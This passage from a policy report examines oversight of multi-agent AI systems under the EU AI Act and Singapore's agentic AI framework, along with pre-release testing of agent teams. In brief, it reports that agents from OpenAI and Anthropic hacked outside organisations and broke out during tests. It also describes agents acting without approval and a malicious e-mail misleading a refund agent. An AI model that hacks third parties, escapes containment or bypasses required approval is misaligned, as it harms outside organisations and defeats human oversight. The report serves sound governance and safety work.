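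An organisation can also leave the singular tier without noticing. A customer-service agent built to talk to people becomes part of a larger system when a customer sends an agent instead. The customer's decision has then changed the organisation's tier, although Reid and colleagues say that the organisation's own deployment decisions determine it.

In an earlier version of the off-switch paper, Agrawal and colleagues show why shared rules matter by imagining two countries whose cyber-defence agents detect the same threat. If both agents wait for approval, each country gets a payoff of 6, and if both act without it, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent does best by matching the other, so it should act if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. Each government can restrain only its own agent, so neither can secure the better outcome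 alone, but a treaty with a way to check compliance might.

In the open tier, an organisation may have nobody to make such an agreement with. It can limit what its own agents accept from unknown parties and cut them off if necessary, but anything further depends on voluntary standards and public infrastructure. Reid and colleagues identify these gaps but don't recommend a policy to fill them.

### One system or several under EU law

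The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Those outputs, such as predictions or decisions, can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The definition doesn't limit how many models or agents a system can contain. A team of agents that receives job applications and returns a shortlist fits the definition, but each subagent that assesses one application might fit it too.

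Other parts of the Act support treating the team as one system when a single company sells it for a single purpose. Most duties fall on the provider and depend on the system's intended purpose. Article 25 also covers high-risk systems that include AI systems from other suppliers, and requires written agreements with those suppliers. A team can therefore be one system that contains several others. How the Act applies is less clear when an employer combines agents it bought separately, or when agents start cooperating without anyone having planned it.

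The question matters for Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

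Treating the team as one system fits the purpose of Article 14 better, because the combined result is what affects the applicant. Suppose the hiring team has a stop button that halts the coordinator while five subagents go on rejecting applicants. The button is clearly inadequate if the team is one system. If every agent is a separate system, each could have a working stop button and an understandable output, yet nobody might be able to explain how the results combined into a shortlist.

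Companies do not yet have to meet these requirements. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Many teams will never fall under Article 14, since ordinary programming is not a high-risk use.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

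The Act's rules already require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks their models pose. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations.

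Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

The Commission had not announced formal proceedings by 6 December. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January. A company that has broken the rules could be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

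The main legal dispute is over the Act's exemption for research. Both companies' agents broke out during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, these duties concern the model, not a team as such. Some dangers appear only when hundreds of copies of a model work together, so a developer will find them only if its risk assessment covers groups as well as single agents.

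### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's guidance is clearer about teams. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agentic system as software made up of one or more agents, which may work individually or together, so a team counts as one system. The framework distinguishes agents that work in sequence, agents under a supervisor, and a swarm whose members work at the same time and hand tasks to one another.

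IMDA's framework adapts Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy but has four instead of five. IMDA considers it impractical to oversee every workflow continuously at scale, so it recommends requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

IMDA also wants organisations to check the people who give approval, for instance by tracking how often they override an agent and how quickly they respond. This tracking would help identify reviewers who approve every request within two seconds.

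According to the framework, teams also have a safety advantage because each agent can have its own permissions. In a team that handles refunds, the agent that reads customers' e-mails needs no access to the payment system, so a malicious e-mail could mislead that agent without giving the attacker direct control of payments. A single agent doing the whole job would need access to both the e-mails and the payment system. The protection is weaker if the agent that makes payments accepts whatever the e-mail agent tells it.

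The January version of Singapore's framework asked organisations to test the whole workflow and the multi-agent system, according to *Launch of new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. This conflicts with approving agents one at a time. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Singapore's framework gives more specific advice on teams than the EU's rules, which can be enforced with fines.

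### What developers test before release

System cards contain few tests of teams. In August 2026, Anderson counted only some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, the simulated contest between businesses. This count is slightly too low, because the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also gave team scores. However, the September card for their successors included team tests only for programming.

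These tests measure how much a team gets done, except for Vending Bench Arena, which examines how agents behave as competitors and not how they behave when they share a task. None of them shows whether a team would stop when told to, or keep to an ethical limit after dividing up the work. Anthropic's experiments with peer agents come closer to testing this, but Anthropic published them separately from its system cards. Anderson points out that a test of one agent might reveal the same harmful act but could not show how a group would develop over time.

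Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the whole team in an isolated environment, starting with few agents and a narrow range of actions. Testers should then introduce faults, such as a missing subagent or contradictory results, and see whether the team contains them or makes them worse. The test has to run for many rounds because some failures take time to spread.

Such tests need many runs because the same team can behave differently each time. If a team completes 300 independent test runs without breaking a rule, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it breaks the rule in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. Doing this for all 15,504 teams in the earlier example would take more than 4.6 million runs. It would be more practical to test the few teams a company intends to use and have the harness prevent the coordinator from forming any others. A change to the team would require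 a new approval, as with an autonomy certificate.
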